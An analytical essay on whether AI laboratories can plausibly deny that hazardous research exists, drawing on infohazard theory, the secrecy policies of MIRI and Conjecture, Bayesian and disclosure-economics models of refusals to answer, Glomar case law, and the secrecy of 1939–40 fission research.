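# Whether an organisation can plausibly deny that dangerous research exists when knowledge moves freely

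## What is hidden, from whom, and why

Research organisations keep secrets for ordinary reasons, such as profit and the wish to publish first. Some discoveries call for secrecy because they could hurt people if they spread, like the design of a fission bomb or a change that makes a virus pass more easily between people. Governments and laboratories have long tried to keep the content of such discoveries from those who might misuse it, and some have also tried to hide that the discoveries exist. Hiding a discovery's existence looks especially hard in artificial intelligence, where researchers change employers, talk to people at other companies and build on the same published papers.

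Suppose an AI laboratory finds a training method that makes a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, fifty times cheaper to produce. Only a handful of rich companies could afford it before, but with the new method a small group could. The laboratory's leaders decide not to publish. A month later, a journalist writes to ask whether the company has found any way to make such capabilities much cheaper.

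The leaders could hide four separate things. The first is the subject, that the laboratory works on the cost of this capability. The second is the existence of a result. The third is the finding, for instance that one unusual kind of training data accounts for most of the result. The fourth is the recipe, meaning the code, settings and data with which somebody else could reproduce it. The finding and the recipe together make up the content of the discovery. Whoever holds the recipe can usually work out the other three, but knowing the subject may reveal none of the others. The journalist has not asked for any content, so keeping the files secure does not settle how the company should reply.

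*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this kind of danger its usual name. An information hazard, often shortened to "infohazard", is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues these harms but leaves open how they weigh against the benefits of knowing, so calling a result an information hazard does not by itself show that anyone should hide it.

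How long an organisation could hide dangerous research depends on information mobility, which is how easily knowledge passes between organisations through job changes, conversation, publication, products and theft. Bostrom notes that a firm can learn from a competitor by watching how it makes and markets its products, taking those products apart or recruiting its staff. He also suggests that military technology may leak faster as the leader's advantage grows. If the same holds for AI, the leading laboratory, which has the most to hide, would also have the most trouble keeping its research secret.

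### What it means to deny a result plausibly

The term "plausible deniability" comes from politics and intelligence work, where officials arrange an operation so that they can later deny having ordered it. The operation itself may be widely known, even if responsibility for it is disputed. With hazardous research, the dispute is over whether a hazardous result exists at all. An organisation has deniability in this sense if its answer leaves an outsider hardly more confident than before that such a result exists.

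Probability theory makes this exact. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer if there is a result) ÷ P(answer if there is none).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory has a particular result, which is odds of 1 to 9. The laboratory, when asked, replies that it does not discuss unpublished work. If a laboratory with the result would give this reply nine times in ten, and one without it would do so three times in ten and otherwise say no, then the reply is three times as likely from a laboratory that has the result. The odds rise to 3 to 9, and the outsider's estimate rises to 25 per cent. If the reply were equally likely in both cases, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

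So deniability depends less on how the answer is worded than on what the organisation would have said if it had nothing to hide. A lie can also pass the test, as long as outsiders believe it. The test measures only how much the answer changes an outsider's belief. An outsider who is already 90 per cent sure that the research exists, because former employees have talked, will stay near 90 per cent whatever the press office writes, and by then there is little secrecy left to protect.

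### The case for hiding existence

Admitting that a recipe exists may be dangerous even if the recipe itself stays secret. Bostrom gives two reasons. The first is that a general idea can do damage without any detailed specification. He calls this an idea hazard, as distinct from a data hazard such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, for example, may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. The second is that sometimes it is enough to demonstrate that something is possible. Any line of research may lead nowhere, so a team that would have given up after six failed months has reason to continue once it knows that somebody else succeeded.

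His other reason is what he calls an attention hazard. A person who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, most of them poor. Anyone who points to a potent one shortens that search, even if the method was published years ago. By his argument, even the subject of a laboratory's work can be worth hiding.

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in March 2022, applies to information that would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It lists five examples of presumed hazards. Three are leaks of code, a technique or a theory that makes neural networks train faster. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff must not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used such a technique to speed up training, or even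 that it is interested in doing so. Anyone can read the papers, but Conjecture wanted to avoid hinting at which of them deserved a closer look.

Bostrom himself acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Anyone who wants to hide the existence of a result must therefore also avoid appearing to hide something, which is much harder than locking up a file.

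The case for secrecy also depends on what people already expect. If every competitor assumes that costs will fall, they learn little from news that costs have fallen somewhere. But news that someone has achieved a capability most researchers thought out of reach could redirect whole teams.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies alignment, the problem of making highly capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Computer scientists, by contrast, routinely post papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described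 MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. The article quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

MIRI preferred to delay publishing its research, possibly for a very long time, partly because the results might be dangerous. Its researchers were trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means for a system to optimise for something, and they could not tell in advance which insights would also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI explained the difficulty with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to control rounding errors, makes no computation faster, so its discoverer could publish without worry. Probability theory cannot by itself tell a picture of a cat from any other picture, but it was central to how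 people arrived at the machine learning that can. If MIRI's insights resembled probability theory, publishing them might hasten the systems that MIRI feared, and it could take years to find out which comparison was right.

The other reasons were more mundane. The staff thought themselves short of time and preferred research to writing up half-formed ideas, which few outsiders had used anyway. They had also noticed that they censored themselves. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new rule let them share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only when someone proposed to publish it. MIRI expected the rule to hurt recruitment, fundraising, collaboration and feedback from outside, and said the harm was likely to be substantial.

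The rule is less sweeping than it sounds when measured against the four things that the laboratory in the example could hide. MIRI was open about its subject. It named its themes, including a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand than the methods behind today's neural networks, and mentioned that much of the code was in the programming language Haskell. It withheld findings and recipes, but guarded the existence of results only loosely. Nate Soares, the executive director, remarked in the announcement that he had stumbled on a solution to one of the institute's older problems and that a paper would follow at some point.

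The rule does well on the probability test, however, when the secret is the existence of a *dangerous* result. It covers harmless and harmful results alike, and MIRI had given several ordinary reasons for its silence, so an outsider who sees no paper can infer almost nothing. MIRI did not present this as a purpose of the policy, but it is probably the policy's most useful feature for anyone who wants deniability without lying.

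### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture classified each of its projects as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project was open to looser groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, and a public one to everybody. Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it, and one coordinator, the chief executive Connor Leahy, had access to them all. Any new technical project that could conceivably make AI more capable started out as secret.

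Conjecture justified these divisions with a short calculation. If each of 30 people keeps every secret with probability *p*, the probability that all of them do is *p* to the power of 30. That is 74 per cent when *p* is 99 per cent, 21 per cent when *p* is 95 per cent, and 4 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that people are equally discreet and act independently, which is not true of real colleagues, but it shows why a secret known to the whole company is unlikely to last. The odds should be worse for hiding that research exists than for hiding its content, because leaking the content requires copying files or explaining at length, whereas one boast over dinner can reveal that the research exists. The accompanying advice to staff warns against bragging to romantic interests.

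In general, people on secret projects may tell others that they work on secret projects, "but nothing more". Ideally, nobody without a need to know learns how many such projects there are, who works on them or what they are about. At a conference, employees may mention that the company has secret projects even if they belong to none, so mentioning them doesn't reveal who works on one. Because projects become secret on suspicion alone, the existence of a secret project is only weak evidence of a hazardous result.

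Conjecture therefore tried to hide all four things, including the subject, and was willing to disclose only that it was hiding things. Its policy calls for "meta-honesty", which means that staff who are asked directly should say that they follow a policy of concealment and explain why. But the accompanying advice is to mostly avoid implying that infohazards exist and to steer the conversation to other work. An employee can follow both until someone asks directly, as the journalist did. Meta-honesty then requires the employee to admit to the policy, though not to any particular result.

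### What became of the two policies

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017, whose details it had declined to share, had "largely failed". In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its priorities and began to argue for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It kept some research going, but it is unclear whether nondisclosure is still the default. Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the withheld work was ever dangerous, because failed and successful closed research look much alike. The data Clark hoped for have been thin for the same reason.

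Conjecture made its policy binding on all employees and published it, partly so that others could hold the company to it. According to Conjecture's *A Retrospective After 8 Months of Work*, many people had voiced support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was drawing to a close, and he became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Much of the policy depends on a working company. The penalty for a deliberate leak is dismissal, and under the standing version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the coordinator's role passes from the chief executive down through the other senior posts. Once those posts are gone, the secrets depend on any non-disclosure agreements still in force and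 on each person's fear for their reputation. Conjecture had conceded from the start that trust between organisations depended mostly on that fear.

### Four audiences for one answer

Both organisations expected to tell some people more than others. MIRI wanted to be able to share a finding with other closed research groups while withholding it from the public, and Conjecture's private level served a similar purpose. A laboratory can also brief a government agency in confidence, but this adds to the 30 people in the calculation. Selective disclosure doesn't help with the journalist, because the article will reach rivals, hostile states, regulators and the public at the same time.

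These readers will respond differently to the same words. A newspaper reader whose estimate moves from 10 to 25 per cent, as in the earlier example, will feel vaguely uneasy. A rival laboratory may find it worth assigning a few engineers for a month, since the cost is trivial compared with the possible gain and its engineers can guess better than any journalist where to look. A foreign intelligence service may treat the change as a reason to choose one target over another. AI companies do have to reckon with espionage. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy and that the FBI had arrested the suspect. A regulator might take the same 25 per cent as grounds for demanding documents.

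The company wants regulators and the public to learn enough to trust it, and rivals and spies to learn nothing. It cannot achieve this by wording its statements to journalists carefully, because rivals and spies can read whatever the public reads. Critics of secrecy add that the company also has its own reasons to withhold information from regulators and the public, and that outsiders cannot distinguish those reasons from concern for safety.

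## What a refusal to answer reveals

A company that cannot give regulators one public answer and spies another may decide to give nobody an answer. How much that reveals depends on how often the company refuses when it has nothing to hide. Let *p* be the probability that an outsider assigns to a hazardous result before asking. Let *s* be the frequency with which an organisation that has no such result refuses to answer anyway. If an organisation that does have one always refuses, Bayes' rule gives

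probability after a refusal = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × s).

Suppose again that the outsider's estimate starts at 10 per cent. A company that refuses every question of this kind has an *s* of 1, and its refusal leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. If a company with nothing to hide would refuse only one time in five, a refusal raises the estimate to about 36 per cent. If it would refuse only one time in twenty, the estimate rises to about 69 per cent.

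This suspicion arises because the company issues honest denials. A company with an *s* of 0.2 and no hazardous result says "no" four times in five, and an outsider who trusts that answer lowers the estimate to zero. Overall, the outsider hears a refusal 28 per cent of the time, and 36 per cent of 28 per cent is the 10 per cent that the outsider began with. A refusal therefore raises the estimate further when honest denials are more frequent.

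No company publishes its *s*, so outsiders guess it from the questions the company has answered before. Someone who has seen the company answer 19 out of 20 comparable questions will put *s* near 0.05. The guess is rough, because outsiders don't know which earlier refusals were innocent, but a rival deciding where to put a few engineers doesn't need a precise figure.

### Why silence unravels

An innocent organisation could keep *s* at 1 by never answering anything, but it usually gains by answering. Economists call the basic result of this incentive unravelling. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, credits it to two 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

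Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses students' grades to explain what silence reveals. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that at first only students with 3.8 or more show theirs to employers. An employer who sees no grade then expects the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by showing their grade. Once they do, the expected grade of a silent student falls to 2.45, so students above 2.45 show theirs too. This continues until only a student with 2.0 has nothing to gain from showing their grade, and employers treat silence as a 2.0.

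The same argument can be made about a laboratory, with the harmlessness of its results in place of the grades. If everyone knew that the laboratory had results, and it could prove how harmless they were without losing anything by doing so, outsiders would be right to assume the worst from its silence. The argument fails if disclosures can be false, if disclosing has drawbacks, or if outsiders don't know there is anything to disclose.

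A disclosure cost stops the unravelling partway. Smith takes this version from Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the best news, and disclosure costs *c*. A party at the threshold *T* gets *T* − *c* if it discloses and *T*/2, the average value of the silent parties, if it stays silent. These are equal at the threshold, so *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 keeps everyone below 0.2 silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses and silence carries no information.

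### Why silence can still protect

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not damage the business. One of his answers is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so a manager with bad news can hide among those who know nothing. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

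The uniform case shows how good a hiding place this is. Values again run from 0 to 1, where 0 now stands for the most dangerous result and 1 for a harmless one. A party has information with probability *q*. A party without any stays silent, because it cannot prove its ignorance, and outsiders credit it with the average value of 0.5. An informed party speaks if its value is above what outsiders assume about the silent, so the value that outsiders assign to silence is also the disclosure threshold *T*. The silent then consist of a share 1 − *q* who know nothing and a share *qT* who are hiding something, whose average value is *T*/2. Hence

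T = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT].

The solution is T = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)), and the chance that a silent party is hiding something is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Chance of being informed (*q*) | Disclosure threshold | Share of parties that stay silent | Chance that a silent party is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

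The share of parties with something to hide is almost the same in the top two rows, at 21 per cent of all parties when *q* is 0.5 and 22 per cent when *q* is 0.9. But the share of honestly ignorant parties drops from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, so those with something to hide have far fewer ignorant parties to hide among. A falling *s* has the same effect, but here the effect results from the parties' own incentives.

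### How well a laboratory fits the model

Dye's model fits well when the question is about a particular result, because outsiders rarely know whether a laboratory has it. The model fits broad questions less well. Smith doubts that it explains silence about company earnings, because a firm almost certainly has some information about its own earnings. Likewise, a laboratory with a large team that tests its systems for hacking ability almost certainly has some idea how well they hack, so *q* is close to 1 and silence hides very little. Most outsiders would put *q* much lower for a narrow question, such as whether one unusual kind of training data makes the capability fifty times cheaper.

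The unravelling argument assumes that disclosure is free and checkable, which fits this case badly. Showing a recipe would prove that a laboratory has it, but would also cause the harm the laboratory wants to prevent. A laboratory without one has only its word to offer, because no inspector can search everything its staff know. That slows the unravelling, since a denial from a company nobody trusts does little to distinguish it from a guilty one.

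The cost of disclosure also matters, but Verrecchia's assumption that it is fixed is too simple. Smith mentions the common criticism that it should depend on the information being disclosed, and with hazardous research it plainly does. An organisation loses almost nothing by announcing a harmless result but may lose a great deal by announcing a dangerous one, so silence should be concentrated among dangerous results even more than a fixed cost would imply.

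The models assume that the party wants to look as good as possible to one audience, but a method that cuts costs fiftyfold would delight a laboratory's investors and alarm its regulators. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which very good news may provoke somebody else to act against the firm, and in some of its equilibria the firm discloses only middling results. An AI company could easily do the same, announcing its ordinary advances and keeping quiet about its failures and its most powerful discoveries. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether a project the company didn't discuss was a disappointment or a breakthrough.

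### The Glomar Explorer

Refusals to answer acquired a standard wording in the 1970s, after a salvage operation at sea. Radiolab's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2019) tells the story with the help of two former CIA employees. In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA commissioned a ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to lift the wreck from three miles down with an enormous claw, and the billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about mining manganese. In the summer of 1974 the claw gripped the submarine, but most of the hull broke off on the way up and sank again.

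On 19 March 1975 the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page. President Ford discussed a response with his advisers the same day, according to Unredacted (2012). Other reports described how the CIA had tried to persuade editors to hold the story back. The journalist Harriet Phillippi requested the CIA's records of those attempts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American law that lets people demand federal records. The agency answered that, in the interest of national security, it could neither confirm nor deny the government's involvement.

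A CIA lawyer, whom Radiolab calls by the pseudonym Walt Logan, says he wrote the formula in about half an hour. David Sharp, who worked on the mission, explains why the agency needed one. If it admitted that it had recovered nothing about the missiles, the Soviets could stop worrying about their warheads, and if it claimed to have recovered something, it would be lying. The CIA therefore had a reason to refuse even though the operation had mostly failed. A refusal reveals little only if the organisation would have a reason to refuse even after a failure. A laboratory without a breakthrough may have a similar reason if it wants its rivals to wonder whether it has made one.

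Phillippi sued. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, compared her to someone who may not see a document that reads either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". The judges sent the case back, although the ruling is often remembered as a victory for the agency. They told the CIA to justify its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible before asking a judge to read secret affidavits. By then the government had retreated from its original refusal to confirm or deny any involvement with the ship, because of papers it had disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case. Phillippi eventually lost, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981) records a later decision that the CIA did not have to hand over the documents about its dealings with the press.

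The reply came too late to hide the operation's existence, because anyone who had read the front page was already fairly sure that the CIA had gone after a submarine. The refusal could still hide what the claw had brought up, and it spared both governments an official admission.

### When officials have already said it

Agencies other than the CIA now also give the neither-confirm-nor-deny reply, or Glomar response. Radiolab found examples from the Treasury, the Department of Commerce and the Centers for Disease Control. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2025), a campaign group had asked six intelligence agencies about surveillance involving 48 named current and former members of congressional intelligence committees, and all six gave the reply. If five had said "no", the group could have inferred a good deal from the sixth agency's refusal.

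An agency can no longer refuse to confirm or deny that records exist once it has officially acknowledged them. In the best-known example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA in January 2010 for records on the use of drones to kill targeted individuals. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any because, it said, an answer would show whether it at least had an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes. By the time the appeal was decided, President Obama had talked about the strikes in a live internet forum, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had defended them in a speech. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, had told an audience in 2009 that the strikes were very precise and "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders.

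In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". The CIA had declined to confirm or deny that it held records on drone strikes, although President Obama, his counterterrorism adviser John Brennan and CIA director Leon Panetta had all discussed such strikes publicly. None of them had mentioned documents, but Panetta could hardly have vouched for the precision of the strikes without having seen a single document about them, so his remarks also revealed that the agency had records.

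The CIA lost the dispute over whether it could refuse to confirm that records existed, but the ruling did not require it to release their contents. The court sent the case back so that the parties could argue about what the agency had to reveal. It left open a "no number, no list" reply, in which an agency admits that it has records but declines to count or describe them. A laboratory could do the same, admitting that it holds hazardous results without saying how many there are or what they concern.

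Courts are much stricter about who must make the acknowledgement. A Senate committee reported in 2014 that 14 detainees at Guantanamo Bay had remained under the CIA's "operational control" after their transfer to military custody. James Connell, a lawyer for one of them, asked the CIA for its records on this. It released two redacted documents, withheld a third and refused to confirm or deny having any others. The D.C. Circuit ruled against him in *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), holding that an earlier disclosure overrides such a refusal only if it matches the information requested, is as specific, and comes from the agency itself or from someone who speaks for its parent, such as the president. The Senate's report didn't qualify, even though the CIA had commented on a draft and helped to decide what the committee could publish. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case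 in June 2025, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*.

The judges defend the rule because information from outside an agency may be wrong, whereas the agency's own confirmation would remove any remaining doubt. That is reasonable, since moving from 90 per cent confidence to certainty is still a change. But the rule protects the agency's legal right to refuse, and doesn't control what outsiders believe. A foreign intelligence service reading the Senate's report didn't need to know whether it counted as official. Nor will a rival laboratory ignore what a former employee says just because the company hasn't confirmed it.

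Officials sometimes exploit this gap. Dina Temple-Raston, who covered counterterrorism for the American broadcaster NPR, told Radiolab that the government might give the standard refusal to a request about drones on Monday, then brief reporters on the same programme on Tuesday, provided they named nobody. She thought officials believed they kept their deniability as long as no name was attached. They may have been right legally, but by the Bayesian test they had lost most of their deniability, at least with anyone who trusted the briefing.

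### Can an honest speaker refuse often enough?

In *Meta-Honesty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that nobody can consistently follow a policy of refusing to answer both when they have something to hide and when they don't, although the arithmetic seems to favour it. Suppose that he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller, and a friend asks what he was doing. Refusing to answer gives him away unless he also refuses when asked about nights he spent at home. And because he might have had any number of other things to hide, he would have to refuse nearly every question anyone asked him. He adds that, in practice, police officers who ask the question will not know about his long habit of refusing and will not be impressed by it.

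Yudkowsky would rather answer most questions truthfully, lie only where an unusually honest person would lie, and be frank about which situations those are. He calls this "meta-honesty", a name Conjecture also used for its own policy. He acknowledges a drawback: someone who knows he would lie to protect a fugitive learns nothing about fugitives when he says he stayed at home. A laboratory that openly reserved the right to lie about hazardous results would be in the same position. People would learn no more from its denial that such results exist than from a refusal to answer, and they might trust its other denials somewhat less.

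*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* disputes the claim that people cannot consistently refuse to confirm or deny things. People who know each other could agree in advance to treat every statement about their lives as if it ended with "or I don't want to tell you". They could then chat normally and still withhold things. This makes refusing less socially awkward, but it weakens every answer. If a company did the same with everything it said about safety, a regulator could place very little trust in its assurances.

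A less demanding policy is to refuse to answer only some of the time. The *Glomarization FAQ* (2023) claims that a person who robs banks on 1 per cent of days can hide this by refusing to account for 2 per cent of days, or 10 per cent for extra safety. But by Bayes' rule, if the robber refuses on 2 per cent of days, half the refusals fall on days with a robbery, and even at 10 per cent one refusal in ten does. A one-in-two chance of guilt may be low enough to protect the robber from a jury, which needs proof, but it would be far too high for a laboratory hiding research from a rival, who needs only a reason to look.

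A commenter on the earlier post objected that people with a lot to conceal are more likely to adopt a policy of refusing to answer. If laboratories with hazardous results are twice as likely to adopt one, then announcing the policy raises an outsider's estimate that a laboratory has such results from 10 per cent to about 18. The best time to announce it is before there is anything to hide, and the FAQ's writer posted it in 2023 partly to have a public record of the date. Even so, a 2024 addendum admits to some lapses in the heat of the moment.

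Yudkowsky himself accepts that refusal works in narrow areas. If somebody asked whether his submarine carried nuclear weapons, he could say that he never discusses which submarines do, and most listeners would understand. The question comes up rarely, everyone can see why a navy would refuse to answer it, and the navy loses little by refusing for every submarine. The two sides hardly disagree about such cases. His objection defeats a general policy of refusing, but not a rule that covers one subject and that the speaker has announced beforehand.

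### A company that advertises its successes

Most AI companies routinely answer questions, which makes them more like Yudkowsky's citizen hiding a fugitive than like a navy. They publish test scores, describe new methods and reassure the public about risks. Suppose a journalist asks such a company 20 questions over a year, each about a different dangerous capability. The company answers 19 of them with a plain "no" but declines to comment on cheap network intrusion. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully here. With *s* near 0.05, the journalist's estimate rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

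The company's boasts about its successes also make a refusal to answer more revealing, because they make failure a less plausible explanation. Suppose a rival knows about a project and gives it a 60 per cent chance of failure, a 30 per cent chance of ordinary success and a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous discovery. If the company always announces ordinary successes, its refusal to say how the project went raises the chance of a dangerous discovery only to 14 per cent, because failure is still the most likely explanation. But if the company's projects nearly always work, so that the chance of failure is 10 per cent and the chance of ordinary success is 80 per cent, the same refusal raises the chance of a dangerous discovery from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

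An organisation has one advantage over the citizen, because outsiders expect companies to keep trade secrets. If it never discusses unpublished training methods, for competitive reasons, outsiders learn little when it refuses to discuss a dangerous one. A refusal reveals more when the journalist asks about the danger without asking about the method. Companies like to answer such questions when the answer is reassuring, so a refusal suggests that it isn't.

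Companies negotiating mergers have also been tempted to deny it. In 1977 and 1978 Basic Incorporated, an American manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although talks were under way by the time of the later denials. After the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) made such denials legally risky, the law firm Wachtell Lipton's *No Comment* (1988) urged clients to give that reply instead. But the Los Angeles Times' *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden* predicted that people would take even a "no comment" as confirmation of a merger. They would be right if companies still said "no" whenever there were no talks.

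To do better, an AI company would have to set in advance the domain of questions it won't answer. It might announce that it never says whether unpublished research has made a dangerous capability cheaper, whatever the truth is. It would then need to decide which questions fall under the rule without looking at the answers. It could leave that decision to a press officer who knows nothing about the research. The officer can respond only to the wording of the question, so the reply will be the same whether or not there is a result, which makes *s* 1.

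Deciding what the rule should cover is harder for a company than for a navy. Cheaper training is among the advances AI companies most like to advertise, and a method that makes training cheaper in general probably makes dangerous capabilities cheaper too. If the rule covers all such methods, the company gives up some of its best publicity. If it covers only a few, rivals can use the list of exceptions to work out what the company is studying, even if the results stay hidden.

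The rule also has to hold in years when the company has found nothing. During those years, a chief executive facing a nervous regulator or a competitor's denial will be tempted to say in an interview that there is nothing to worry about. After that, outsiders know that the company comments when the news is good. If it declines to comment six months later, they can infer that it has made a discovery, and roughly when.

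The rule would be hardest to follow when a rumour was false. Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn bad news from another source and managers respond by showing that it is less bad than feared, the managers reveal that they had been withholding information. If a newspaper reported that the company had cut the cost of network intrusion fiftyfold, and the true reduction was fivefold, the company would badly want to correct the report. But any correction would confirm that there was a result, so the company would have to leave the error uncorrected.

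## What missing papers and official reactions reveal

Even if a company answered no questions and corrected no rumours, outsiders could still watch how it carried on its research. It might stop publishing on one subject, hire specialists who then stop appearing at conferences, buy an unusual material in bulk, or put guards on a building. Observers can notice these signs without an informant and weigh them as they would a spoken answer.

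Nuclear weapons programmes left many traces of this sort. By April 1940 American officials had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium, according to Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thinks the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, might have stayed secret if the Americans had not recently set up a long-range system for detecting explosions. The Americans knew nothing of the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in 1953, but they had assumed all along that it existed, so secrecy hid the programme's progress better than its existence.

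An effort to stop something can be just as revealing. In April 1943 Britain's Ministry of Information let slip that saboteurs had blown up a heavy-water plant in Norway. The *New York Times* promptly explained that heavy water might help release "a devastating power" from the atom, as the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) recounts. Readers who had never thought heavy water important now knew that the Allies considered it so.

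### The agreement that Joliot refused

Some physicists tried to hide nuclear research by not publishing it, starting in New York in January 1939. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might yield power or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions for five years and wanted to keep the work from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the matter with him.

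At about this time a telegram from Paris arrived at Columbia for a visiting physicist, and a secretary opened it by mistake. It read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". Szilard had little doubt that this meant Frédéric Joliot's experiments were on fission. Joliot had not begun any fission experiments when the visitor left Paris, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about. Szilard had misread the message, but he was right that Joliot's group was now working on fission. He could infer this from the word "secret" because he already knew what there was to find.

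Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing and promising a cable if they agreed to. He never sent one, and in March the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing independently. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep, but nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

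At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a rival American group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers.

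Joliot's team considered the plan seriously but turned it down. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The group also doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they feared losing credit and research money to whoever broke it. They thought private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A news agency's mistaken report that the Washington group had already announced the same result discouraged them further. Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

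A single refusal was enough because the French could publish what the Americans were holding back. Szilard wanted to keep withholding the American results. He argued that Joliot would have to give in, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, concluded that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, a misunderstanding contributed to Pegram's conclusion. A colleague had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and took this as proof that they had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

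On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments.

### Turner's paper and Breit's committee

Szilard's plan worked a year later, after war had begun in Europe. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and asked the editor not to print it yet. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a manuscript. Turner had worked out that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn into a new element in a reactor, and that this element should also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper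 was secret, implying that there was an official scheme for withholding papers, though none existed yet. Turner then asked the journal to delay publishing his manuscript.

In June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not connected it with fission. Researchers as far away as Britain complained about the publication. If a German physicist had heard about the complaints, he would have known that the letter was worth rereading.

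The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council. Under his plan, editors sent doubtful papers on fission to Breit, who circulated them among a few physicists and advised whether to print them. Physicists whose papers were withheld would eventually get them published with the original date. The government took no part, and nobody was legally obliged to comply. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review*'s editor eventually allowed an issue to go ahead with the papers on the discovery of plutonium.

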